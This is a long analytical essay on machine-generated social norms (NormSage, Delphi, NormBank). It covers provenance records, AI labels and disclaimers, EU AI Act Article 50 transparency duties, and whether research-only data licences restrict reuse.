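NormSage's norm about Pakistani couples shows how the steps would work. The norm, which came from *Citizen Khan*, is that "it is not uncommon" for a bride and groom not to meet before the wedding. In this invented review, five people are asked only whether a couple in Pakistan who are about to marry would have met. Two reviewers from Lahore say almost certainly. A man from a small village says it depends on the families. A woman in Bradford says her grandparents hadn't met but her cousins all had. A recently married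 woman says she had met her husband twice before the wedding, with relatives in the room.

When they see the norm, four of the five say that it is true of some families. None can say how many, and "not uncommon" could mean 5% or 50%. The woman from Bradford holds it back because a social worker who believed it might mistake a forced marriage for an ordinary custom, or suspect force when two families had only arranged an introduction. The editor finds that the source is a comedy about a family in Birmingham, and won't accept the norm until someone finds a survey of marriages in Pakistan.

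## Does stating where a norm came from change how it is read?

The editor in that invented review could trace the norm about Pakistani couples to a sitcom because NormSage stores each norm with its source. Someone who reads the same sentence in a guide or a chatbot's answer usually sees no source, or only a short notice.

Notices attached to machine-generated norms give readers different kinds of information. A disclaimer ("this is not advice") states how the makers want people to use the output. An AI label ("written by a language model") identifies what wrote the sentence. Full provenance lists the evidence, including the passage behind the norm, the population, the date, the model, the reviewers and any disagreement among them.

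A system normally puts the same disclaimer and AI label on everything it produces, so these notices may make a reader more cautious in general, but they can't help her tell a true norm from a false one. Stated provenance might help, because it varies from one norm to the next.

### Delphi's website

The Allen Institute for AI opened Delphi to the public on 14 October 2021, the day it released the preprint. The Verge's *The AI oracle of Delphi uses the problems of Reddit* (2021) describes how visitors typed in a situation and got a verdict such as "it's bad" or "it's acceptable", with a link for sharing it on Twitter. The institute had intended the site mainly for AI researchers. The site received three million unique queries within a few weeks, according to GeekWire's *Teaching artificial intelligence right from wrong*.

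Visitors soon circulated Delphi's worst answers, some silly and others offensive. Colin Allen and Brett Karlan of the University of Pittsburgh, writing for the Carnegie Council, recall that it condemned violently mashing potatoes to feed one's children. The Verge reported that it approved of a white supremacist slogan and rated being straight as more morally acceptable than being gay. More worryingly, a software developer asked whether she should die so that she wouldn't burden her friends and family, and Delphi answered that she should, according to a *New York Times* report reprinted in apicciano's blog post *Can Artificial Intelligence Learn Morality?*.

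The researchers added a disclaimer within days, and soon afterwards required visitors to tick three boxes before asking anything. They also changed the text around the answers. At launch, a question about having an abortion produced "Delphi says: you should". Later, "speculates" replaced "says", and a notice warned that the outputs "should not be used for advice for humans".

Some notices even specified whose views the answers might reflect. Futurism's *Scientists Built an AI to Give Ethical Advice* (2021) reports one that described Delphi's answers as guesses at what an average American might think. Dazed's *An ethical AI trained on human morals has turned racist* quotes another, according to which the answers probably reflect "majority" groups in the United States, such as people who are white, heterosexual, able-bodied and housed.

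"Speculates" was probably the best of these changes, because it stood next to the verdict and would appear in a screenshot. The boxes reached only people who visited the site, not those who saw a verdict on Twitter. Programmers could avoid them too. The npm page for *delphi-ai*, an unofficial software package, shows how a program could send Delphi "Fighting a mummy" and get back "It's wrong" without any notice.

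Allen and Karlan doubted that disclaimers would protect ordinary visitors to Delphi. The people who exposed its flaws were looking for them, but someone with a sincere question might never see a ridiculous answer, and so might be more inclined to credit the "hyperbolically named moral oracle" with some moral authority. Karlan told Futurism that people who don't know much about AI would do this whatever disclaimers the site carried.

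A rough calculation supports the first part of their argument. GeekWire reported that Delphi's accuracy fell from 92.1% in the laboratory to a little over 80% in public use. If each answer has an 80% chance of being acceptable, a visitor who asks three unrelated questions has about a 51% chance (0.8³) of seeing no mistakes. Visitors with ordinary questions probably saw fewer mistakes than this suggests, since other people's attempts to trick Delphi would have lowered the public figure.

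Delphi's makers denied that they were building an authority. Liwei Jiang, who led the research, told Futurism that Delphi "is not built to give people advice" and that the team wanted to show how far machines' moral reasoning falls short of people's. Yejin Choi, the senior researcher, told GeekWire that the fear of a new moral authority was "an irrational response". She said that people treat one another in ethically informed ways without becoming authorities over one another, and she compared training Delphi to teaching a child right from wrong. The institute also added filters to correct the output and began changing how it reviews public releases. Allen and Karlan say that the researchers admitted in a blog post that they had made mistakes, and that the hostility online had surprised them.

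In her reply, Choi explained why nobody should treat Delphi as an authority, but Allen and Karlan feared that people would do so anyway. Unlike a child, Delphi also answered millions of strangers under the name of an oracle. Neither side had evidence about how ordinary visitors read the notices. The site's history doesn't provide any either, because the researchers changed the software and the notices over the same period. A drop in embarrassing answers therefore wouldn't show that anyone had read a disclaimer.

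The site now appears to be out of service. The npm page used to carry a warning that the institute could switch off the connection at any time, and it now lists the package as "permanently broken". This evidence is indirect, since a change to the connection could break the package while the website stayed up. Delphi's verdicts survive in news stories and research papers, and presumably in old social media posts.

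### Experiments with AI labels

Researchers have tested AI labels more carefully than disclaimers. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) had 1,601 Americans rate their support for a policy from 0 to 100, read a message in favour of it, and rate it again. The policies included letting colleges pay student athletes and allowing drug imports. GPT-4o wrote every message, but the researchers told some participants that the author was an expert AI model, told others that it was a human policy expert, and told the rest nothing about the author.

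Support rose by 9.74 points on average, and the labels made no significant difference:

| Comparison | Difference in support after reading | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI label against no label | +0.11 points | −1.73 to +1.96 |
| AI label against human label | −1.04 points | −2.89 to +0.80 |

At the bottom of its range, the AI label would have removed only 1.73 of the message's 9.74-point effect, or about 18%, compared with no label. Of the people who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed the label, so disbelief doesn't explain the result. The labels also had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the message was or whether they intended to share it. Older participants were a partial exception, because the AI label lowered their support by about 3 points compared with the human label.

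Gallegos and colleagues chose policies on which few people had firm views, so their readers were in a similar position to newcomers who don't yet know the local customs. But the messages in their study offered evidence, which readers can judge without knowing who assembled it. A norm statement offers no evidence, so its source might matter more. The word "expert" in the label may also have reassured people who would have distrusted a label that said only "written by AI".

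Experiments on advice, however, have found similar results. In Landes and colleagues' first study, as in the one on flattering chatbots, what people were told about the adviser changed their opinion of it but not how closely they followed its advice. Labels seem to matter somewhat more when people choose between two pieces of advice, as in Meincke and colleagues' experiment, but someone reading a single norm has no alternative to choose.

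Nobody seems to have run a comparable experiment on labels that name a population or show disagreement. The closest evidence is an anecdote about Jim Davies, who knew that Delphi drew on American crowd workers and still looked to its answers for guidance. A figure for disagreement might affect readers more than an AI label does. A reader who learns that 48% of tenants don't mind an early blender can better judge her chances of annoying the neighbours, and knowing who wrote the norm wouldn't help her do that. But a figure could also backfire, because "nine out of ten agree" would make a norm more persuasive even though, in datasets such as Social-Chem-101, that number is a crowd worker's guess.

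### A complete record for one norm

The record below is invented, and shows what full provenance for a version of the blender norm could look like.

| Field | Entry | Error it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "It is rude to run a blender at 5am if the neighbours can hear it." Norm 4471, version 2 | Someone has cut the condition or changed the text |
| Kind of claim | A report of disapproval, not law or health advice | A designer is enforcing it as a rule |
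| Source passage | A forum post: "My upstairs neighbour makes smoothies at 5 and my ceiling shakes." | The model added something the source doesn't support, or the source is a joke |
| Population | Tenants of apartment buildings in three American cities | Someone has applied it to farmhouses, or to another country |
| Dates | Post, March 2023; norm, June 2026; review, July 2026 | The custom has changed since |
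| Model and prompt | The model's name and version, and the full prompt | Other norms from the same version share a fault, or the prompt asked for something rude |
| Automatic check | The same model scored the norm 0.91 for correctness | People have mistaken a model's verdict on its own work for outside evidence |
| Reviewers | Five tenants aged 24 to 71, who gave their own answers before seeing the norm | The reviewers didn't know the custom, or followed the model |
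| Disagreement | Four expected complaints; a nurse who starts work at six thought the norm unfair to shift workers | The norm only looks unanimous, or it burdens people whose objections nobody mentions |
| Survey | None | Somebody has since invented a percentage |
| Release | A named editor, a contact address and a written reason | Nobody answers for the norm |
| Corrections | Version 1 lacked the condition about the neighbours | A system still uses the old version |

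"None" may be the most useful entry in the survey field. A blank could mean that nobody looked for a survey or that somebody forgot to fill in the form, but a designer who reads "none" knows that five tenants are all the evidence there is. The population and date fields matter because, as Talat and colleagues point out, a model trained on people's judgements can at best mimic one population at one time. The record can't settle the nurse's complaint, but it keeps anyone from claiming later that nobody objected. The record also depends on people filling it in accurately, because a false entry would make a bad norm look well supported.

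Existing projects keep parts of such a record. Fung and colleagues, for example, designed NormSage to keep the source dialogue and GPT-3's assessment with each norm. The source alone can show readers that a norm needs better evidence. The norm that Americans commonly eat a light lunch, for instance, came from *Outsourced*, which is about an American salesman sent to India, and the collection contains only 123 turns of dialogue from it. The entries can't list reviewers' objections, because nobody reviewed the norms one by one.

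### How a sentence loses its documentation

Researchers more often document a whole dataset than a single sentence. In 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed "datasheets for datasets", modelled on the sheets that list an electronic component's characteristics and recommended uses. A datasheet answers standard questions about why the dataset was created, what it contains, how the data was collected, which uses suit it and who maintains it. Emily Bender and Batya Friedman's "data statement", from the same year, is meant for language datasets and describes the variety of language, the people who spoke or wrote it, and the people who labelled it.

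Data statements help a designer choose between datasets. From a data statement for Social-Chem-101, for example, she would learn how narrow a group the workers were. But she wouldn't learn who wrote the rule about blenders, or whether that person had ever lived in a flat.

The documentation is also easily lost. Suppose the designer reads it, then copies the blender rule into a chatbot's prompt without the data statement, which would take up space and make no difference to most answers. A user asks the chatbot about living in a shared house, and it rewords the rule as "most people would wait until seven". He adds this to a list of house rules and puts it on the fridge. Although no one has hidden anything, his housemates now have a time limit that no crowd worker wrote and no way to find out where it came from.

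An identifier such as "norm 4471" would let the designer find the full record if she kept it, but it would be lost when the chatbot reworded the norm. Searching for the original by meaning might work, although a search program could have trouble distinguishing two norms that differ only in the country they name. It is safer to put the most important facts in the sentence itself, as in "Four of five American tenants we asked expected complaints about a blender at 5am." A chatbot or a careless user can still drop those facts, but copying the sentence keeps them.

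### What Article 50 requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which began to apply on 2 August 2026, makes some notices compulsory (Morgan Lewis, *EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules*, 2026). The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets the article, but they aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means. Three of the article's duties could affect generated norms.

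Companies must design chatbots and similar systems so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The Commission counts a single question and reply as an interaction, so the rule would cover a site like Delphi's. Its makers might argue that nobody could mistake it for a person. They might also cite the exemption for systems whose sole purpose is scientific research. That exemption ends when a system serves other purposes as well, so a site that millions of people consult about their own lives would probably have trouble relying on it.

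The EU AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated text in a form that software can read, and to make means of detecting it available. EY's *AI Act and Digital Omnibus* notes that systems already on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to comply, a grace period that has just ended. The Commission exempts very short outputs, such as single words and image captions. "It's wrong" would very likely qualify, but it is less clear whether a nine-word norm statement would. Text that passes only between machines is also exempt, so in an arrangement like NORMCRAFT's the generated norm would need no mark, although the chatbot's final answer would. Makers of older collections do not have to mark text generated before 2 August 2026, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*.

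An organisation that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on a matter of public interest must disclose that an AI produced it. This rule probably covers a public guide to what different communities think about vaccination, but not a guide to blender etiquette. A staff handbook on a company's internal network doesn't count as published under this rule.

The duty to disclose doesn't apply if people have reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. The Commission sets a fairly high standard for the review. Reviewers need relevant knowledge and must at least check the facts, since a grammar check isn't enough, and the exception no longer applies if an AI substantively rewrites the text afterward. The publisher should also make public who is responsible and how to reach them. For norm statements, this exception seems to benefit readers, who lose a label that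 probably wouldn't have changed their minds but can complain to whoever is responsible.

The Commission also rules out notices that people can easily miss, such as a line in the terms of use. Delphi's three boxes were harder to overlook. But Article 50 doesn't require platforms or people who merely pass text on to keep its label, so a norm can lose its label when someone shares it.

None of these duties requires providers to say whose opinion a norm represents. The Commission states that providers need not keep a full provenance chain, and a chatbot that announces it is an AI can misdescribe a custom and still comply. One stated aim of the rule on conversations is to help people avoid relying too much on AI systems. Gallegos and colleagues' results suggest that the announcement alone won't achieve this, although the researchers note that labels have other uses, such as letting people decide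 what to read.

### The auditor and the hurried reader

An auditor with complete records can investigate thousands of norms at once. If a source turns out to be satire, she can pull out every norm that came from it. If one version of a model tended to exaggerate disapproval, she can return all of that version's norms to reviewers. She can also count how many norms about a country are supported by any evidence from people who live there, which she couldn't learn from the text of the norms. If designers have kept the norms' identifiers, she can find out which designers still use a norm that its editor has withdrawn.

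A tenant who wants a smoothie before an early shift won't open a record with twelve fields, and she might even take the existence of such a long record as a sign that someone has vouched for the norm. She will read a few extra words at most, and those should tell her whose opinion it is and how many people were asked. She may then notice that "four of five American tenants" doesn't include anyone in her building. No experiment has yet shown whether most readers would notice this, or would act differently if they did. Until one does, provenance probably helps her most when an auditor has used it to remove a false norm before she reads it.

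## Do research-only terms hold?

An auditor can trace a norm only if everyone who copied it kept the record of where it came from. The makers of norm collections can't follow every copy, but several ask people to accept terms before downloading, and some of these terms limit the data to research.

### What users agree to

Ziems and colleagues release the Moral Integrity Corpus for research purposes only and require users to complete a data use agreement. They want to reduce the risk that users misunderstand the ethical assumptions behind the corpus's rules, for example by taking the rules as moral advice. The agreement may achieve this for the people who complete it, but someone who later reads one of the rules in a chatbot's reply won't have seen the agreement.

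The agreement also looks easy to skip. On the download page for *The Moral Integrity Corpus (MIC)*, Ziems, Yu and colleagues ask visitors to complete a "short Data Use Agreement" and then follow a link to the file, but that link is on the same page.

The same page carries a CC BY-SA 4.0 notice. This Creative Commons licence lets anyone copy and adapt a work, even commercially, if they credit its makers and share their adaptations on the same terms. The notice may apply only to the project's code. If it also covers the data, a company could cite it as permission for commercial uses that "research purposes only" seems to exclude.

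Creative Commons licences also forbid "additional restrictions", a term that CUHK Library's *Terms of Use* spell out for a related licence. The ban applies to people who pass a work on, not to its owner, so Ziems and colleagues can ask a downloader for a separate promise. But a downloader who shares the data under the licence can't demand the same promise from the next person.

It isn't clear what counts as research, either. Four of the five researchers did the work at Meta, and they suggest using the corpus to train classifiers that steer chatbots towards better behaviour. A company that trained such a classifier for its own chatbot could call that research, product development or both.

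Ziems and colleagues set terms for NormBank that cover users' conduct. Users tick a box to confirm that they understand the norms aren't advice, and agree not to use them for malicious purposes such as mockery, discrimination or hate speech. The ethics statement doesn't limit the data to research, and it allows for the method being used in production after a new evaluation.

Delphi's code is open to everyone, but people must request the data and the trained model. In the 2025 paper, Jiang and colleagues call Delphi open-source and say that the models and the Norm Bank are publicly available. According to their data statement, however, people must fill in a request form before they receive a download link. The form collects information about the researcher, limits use to research and helps the team track what people do with the data. On the repository page for *An Empirical Investigation of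 Machines' Capabilities for Moral Judgment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues publish the code and a datasheet, but ask anyone who wants the trained model to email Jiang.

That email is the only step in these projects where a named person could clearly refuse. Jiang and colleagues don't say on what grounds she would refuse. The projects' published statements don't specify who would look for breaches or what would happen to anyone who broke the terms.

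In principle, the makers could sue for breach of contract, but they would first have to find out about the breach and then probably show that it caused them a loss, which is hard to do for data they give away. A contract also binds only the people who agreed to it, not someone who finds a copy of the data elsewhere. Copyright might still protect text that people wrote, but it is less likely to protect NormSage's sentences, which GPT-3 wrote, at least in the United States, where copyright requires a human author. Machine-generated norms may therefore be harder to restrict than human-written ones.

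### NormSage's closed data and open software

Fung and colleagues limit NormSage's resources to research and require a data agreement, which they say is meant to prevent malicious use. They also intend to release the software as open source so that the public can audit it. Both aims are reasonable, but the open release undermines the restrictions, because anyone with the software and access to a language model can make a similar collection of norms.

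The source material contains about 140,000 turns of dialogue, or 28,000 stretches of five turns. At 8.6 seconds per stretch, the discovery step would take about 67 hours. GPT-3 cost $0.06 per thousand tokens (words or parts of words) at the time, so having it read all 1.5 million tokens of dialogue once would have cost $90. The prompts, answers and checks would have added to this, but the total would still have been small for a company.

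Fung and colleagues also trained a derivative model, NormSage-mini, on NormSage's output. It is based on the small model GPT-2, and they describe it as an "open and accessible alternative". Its average correctness rating was 3.7 out of 5, against 4.6 for the best version of NormSage. Norms can leave a restricted file through a model like this, because people can use it without opening the data. Fung and colleagues don't explain in the paper whether the data agreement covers such a model.

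The restriction could also exclude people who should be auditing the norms. Suppose a British Pakistani community group wants to check NormSage's norms about Pakistani families for stereotypes. Its members would need the norms more than the software, and they might reasonably wonder whether such a check counts as research. An explicit exception for auditing would settle the question and be easy to add.

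### What happens to terms when people copy data

Evidence from other fields suggests that terms often get lost. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of AI researchers and lawyers, audited more than 1,800 text datasets in 2023. On popular hosting sites, licences were missing more than 70% of the time and error rates exceeded 50%. In a 2024 follow-up, the group found that the terms websites publish for people often don't match their instructions to the programs that collect web pages.

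Withdrawing a dataset doesn't reliably stop its use. In 2021, Kenny Peng, Arunesh Mathur and Arvind Narayanan studied nearly 1,000 papers that cited three collections of images of people. Two of the collections, one from Duke University and one from Microsoft, had gone offline in 2019 after public criticism, but researchers kept using them through copies and derived datasets. Peng and colleagues also found models that had been trained on data with non-commercial terms but released under licences allowing commercial use.

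Norm datasets have begun to spread in similar ways. In December 2024, the German research library TIB added a catalogue entry for the Social-Chem-101 dataset by Forbes and colleagues. The entry credits five people, but only one of them, Maarten Sap, helped to make the dataset. Its homepage link leads to someone else's repository, and it lists no licence. Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, hosts a separate version with 6,000 rows, Holmeister's *Social-Chemistry-101-TR*.

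Neither case shows that anyone broke a promise. Ziems and colleagues tell users of the Moral Integrity Corpus to clone Social-Chem-101's repository and don't mention a form.

The evidence on the Moral Integrity Corpus, which does have an agreement, is more suggestive than conclusive. *Moral Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a project page, offers six open models that find moral faults in chatbot replies and rewrite them. Its definitions of six kinds of moral concern match those on the corpus's download page word for word, except that the definition of loyalty omits "or obligations". One of its examples also looks like an entry from the corpus. It pairs an open question about committing a crime without consequences with the reply "I would rob a bank, but I would feel bad about it afterwards."

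Chen and colleagues probably used the corpus, although both projects could have taken the definitions from an earlier source. If so, they may still have complied with its terms, since they are researchers. But their project page doesn't mention the corpus or its terms, so a company that downloaded the models there would have no reason to think that research-only data was used to build them.

No one seems to have published a systematic search of large models' training data for the restricted norm collections. Such a search would be difficult, because a norm such as "it is rude to interrupt people" could come from a restricted file or from any of thousands of ordinary web pages.

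### Norms are easy to make again

Even if every user obeyed the terms, other people could still get norm statements by asking a chatbot, as they have been able to for years. In the NormBank paper, models received a setting, a behaviour and a label such as "unexpected", and had to supply conditions that would make the label true. Human judges rated the answers correct 46% of the time for the best model trained on NormBank and 61.1% of the time for a version of GPT-3 that had only a few examples in its prompt.

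Training on NormBank did bring some advantages. The trained model's conditions were relevant 97% of the time, compared with 87.8% for GPT-3, which tended to stick to typical situations. Asked when drinking milk would be unexpected on an athletic field, the trained model sensibly answered that it would be for athletes who were playing sports. GPT-3 gave a muddled answer about people who weren't the coach and weren't there to "hydrate". But both systems could write norms, and GPT-3 didn't need the dataset to do it. General models have improved greatly since then, as NORMCRAFT's results with Claude Opus 5.5 show.

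Delphi's training data is also less of an obstacle than its size suggests, since a version of the model came close to full accuracy with a thousandth of it, or roughly 1,700 examples. One person writing a judgement a minute could produce that many in under 30 hours, though the model would then learn that person's opinions. Someone who wanted the original workers' opinions could use the published datasets behind the Norm Bank.

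A restricted collection mainly offers a close match to the judgements of a particular group of workers, which is valuable to a scientist studying those judgements. A careless designer who just wants a list of plausible rules doesn't need that match, and research-only terms won't stop them from generating a list.

### What a gate can still do

Research-only terms can still be worthwhile. A form slows down people who would otherwise copy the file without thinking, and it puts the makers' intentions in writing. A company that has agreed not to present the norms as advice can't easily claim later that it didn't know about the restriction. The terms probably work best on companies with cautious lawyers, but those may be the companies least likely to misuse the norms.

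A record of users may be the most useful result of research-only terms. If an editor finds that a norm about Pakistani weddings is false, the makers can write to everyone who downloaded the dataset. They need to know each person's contact details and which version they took, but they don't need to turn anyone away. The University of Washington's *ODIN Corpus Download*, which offers annotated sentences from many languages, has a form that the university keeps for "internal bookkeeping purposes" and an open licence that allows commercial use.

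Other archives have stronger access controls. A dataset page on Hugging Face has a simple automatic one. TalkBank's *Ground Rules* govern an archive of recorded speech and conversation, CLARINO's *Available Licenses* cover language data in a Norwegian repository, and NITRC's *Modified Attribution-NonCommercial-ShareAlike 4.0 (No Resharing)* is from a brain-imaging research site.

| Gate | What the user must do | Who can refuse |
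|---|---|---|
| University of Washington, ODIN | Fill in a form and accept an open licence | Apparently nobody |
| Hugging Face, gated dataset | Log in, accept conditions and share contact details | Nobody, if access follows automatically |
| TalkBank, clinical recordings | Be a faculty researcher or clinician and obtain a password | The archive |
| CLARINO, sign-language corpus | Submit a research plan and agree not to redistribute the data | The rights holder |
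| NITRC, modified licence | Sign an agreement, get approval for a stated use and not share the data without written consent | The data owner |

The NITRC licence bans commercial use of the data and, unlike the norm projects' terms, of any AI model derived from it. TalkBank likewise says that its non-commercial licence rules out use in commercial products such as large language models. Whether a licence can legally prevent people from training commercial models on the data depends partly on the country, but users at least know what the owners expect.

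Access rules this strict make most sense when copying itself can hurt someone. TalkBank's clinical collections include recordings of people with dementia and brain injuries, and nobody can take back a recording once it has spread. A sentence about blenders contains no such private information. For most norms, the burden that strict access rules place on students, independent researchers and the communities the norms describe seems too great.

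Some of the material behind the norms is sensitive. NormSage's sources include text messages from volunteers in a paid research programme, and Fung and colleagues say they use the conversations for research only. Ziems and colleagues release NormBank workers' answers to surveys about their politics and moral outlook. Dataverse, a research-data service, asks users in its *Community Norms* not to try to identify research subjects, but these norms are "not a binding contractual agreement", which makes them too weak for personal messages.

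Full provenance is difficult because a complete record would include the source passage, which may be somebody's private message. Makers could publish the norm, the population, the dates and the reviewers' objections, and let only approved auditors see the passage. The public would then know what kind of evidence the norm was based on, and someone independent could check it.

### Limiting uses instead of users

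Research-only terms separate users by purpose, which is a poor match for the risk. Delphi's website, the best-known public display of machine-made moral verdicts, was a research project, so research-only terms would have allowed it. The same terms could forbid a company from showing its customers a norm together with the population and evidence behind it, though that would do less harm.

A behavioural-use licence lists forbidden uses. The best-known examples, the Responsible AI Licenses, let people use and share a model, often commercially, but ban uses such as harassment or certain automated decisions about people's rights. Anyone who passes on the model or a derivative must pass on the bans too. BigScience, an international research collaboration, released its language model BLOOM under such a licence in 2022. NormBank's agreement similarly bans mockery, discrimination and hate speech,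 but Ziems and colleagues don't say that users must extend the ban to anyone they share the data with.

A licence for norm statements could forbid anyone from showing a norm to the public without saying whose opinion it is, and from penalising a person under a norm without showing it to them. Readers could help enforce the first term, because they can see when an attribution is missing. The second would be harder to enforce, because a person who gets a refusal from a chatbot may not know that it was based on a norm.

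Such licences also have drawbacks. Developers have to read unfamiliar terms, and people can dispute what a word like "discrimination" covers. In 2023, the Allen Institute for AI, which ran Delphi's website, used a licence with use restrictions for Dolma, a large training dataset. It switched to an ordinary open licence the following year. A designer who finds the terms for a norm collection too demanding can also ask a general chatbot for a new set of norms, which will come without a NormBank licence or any record of whose opinions they are.
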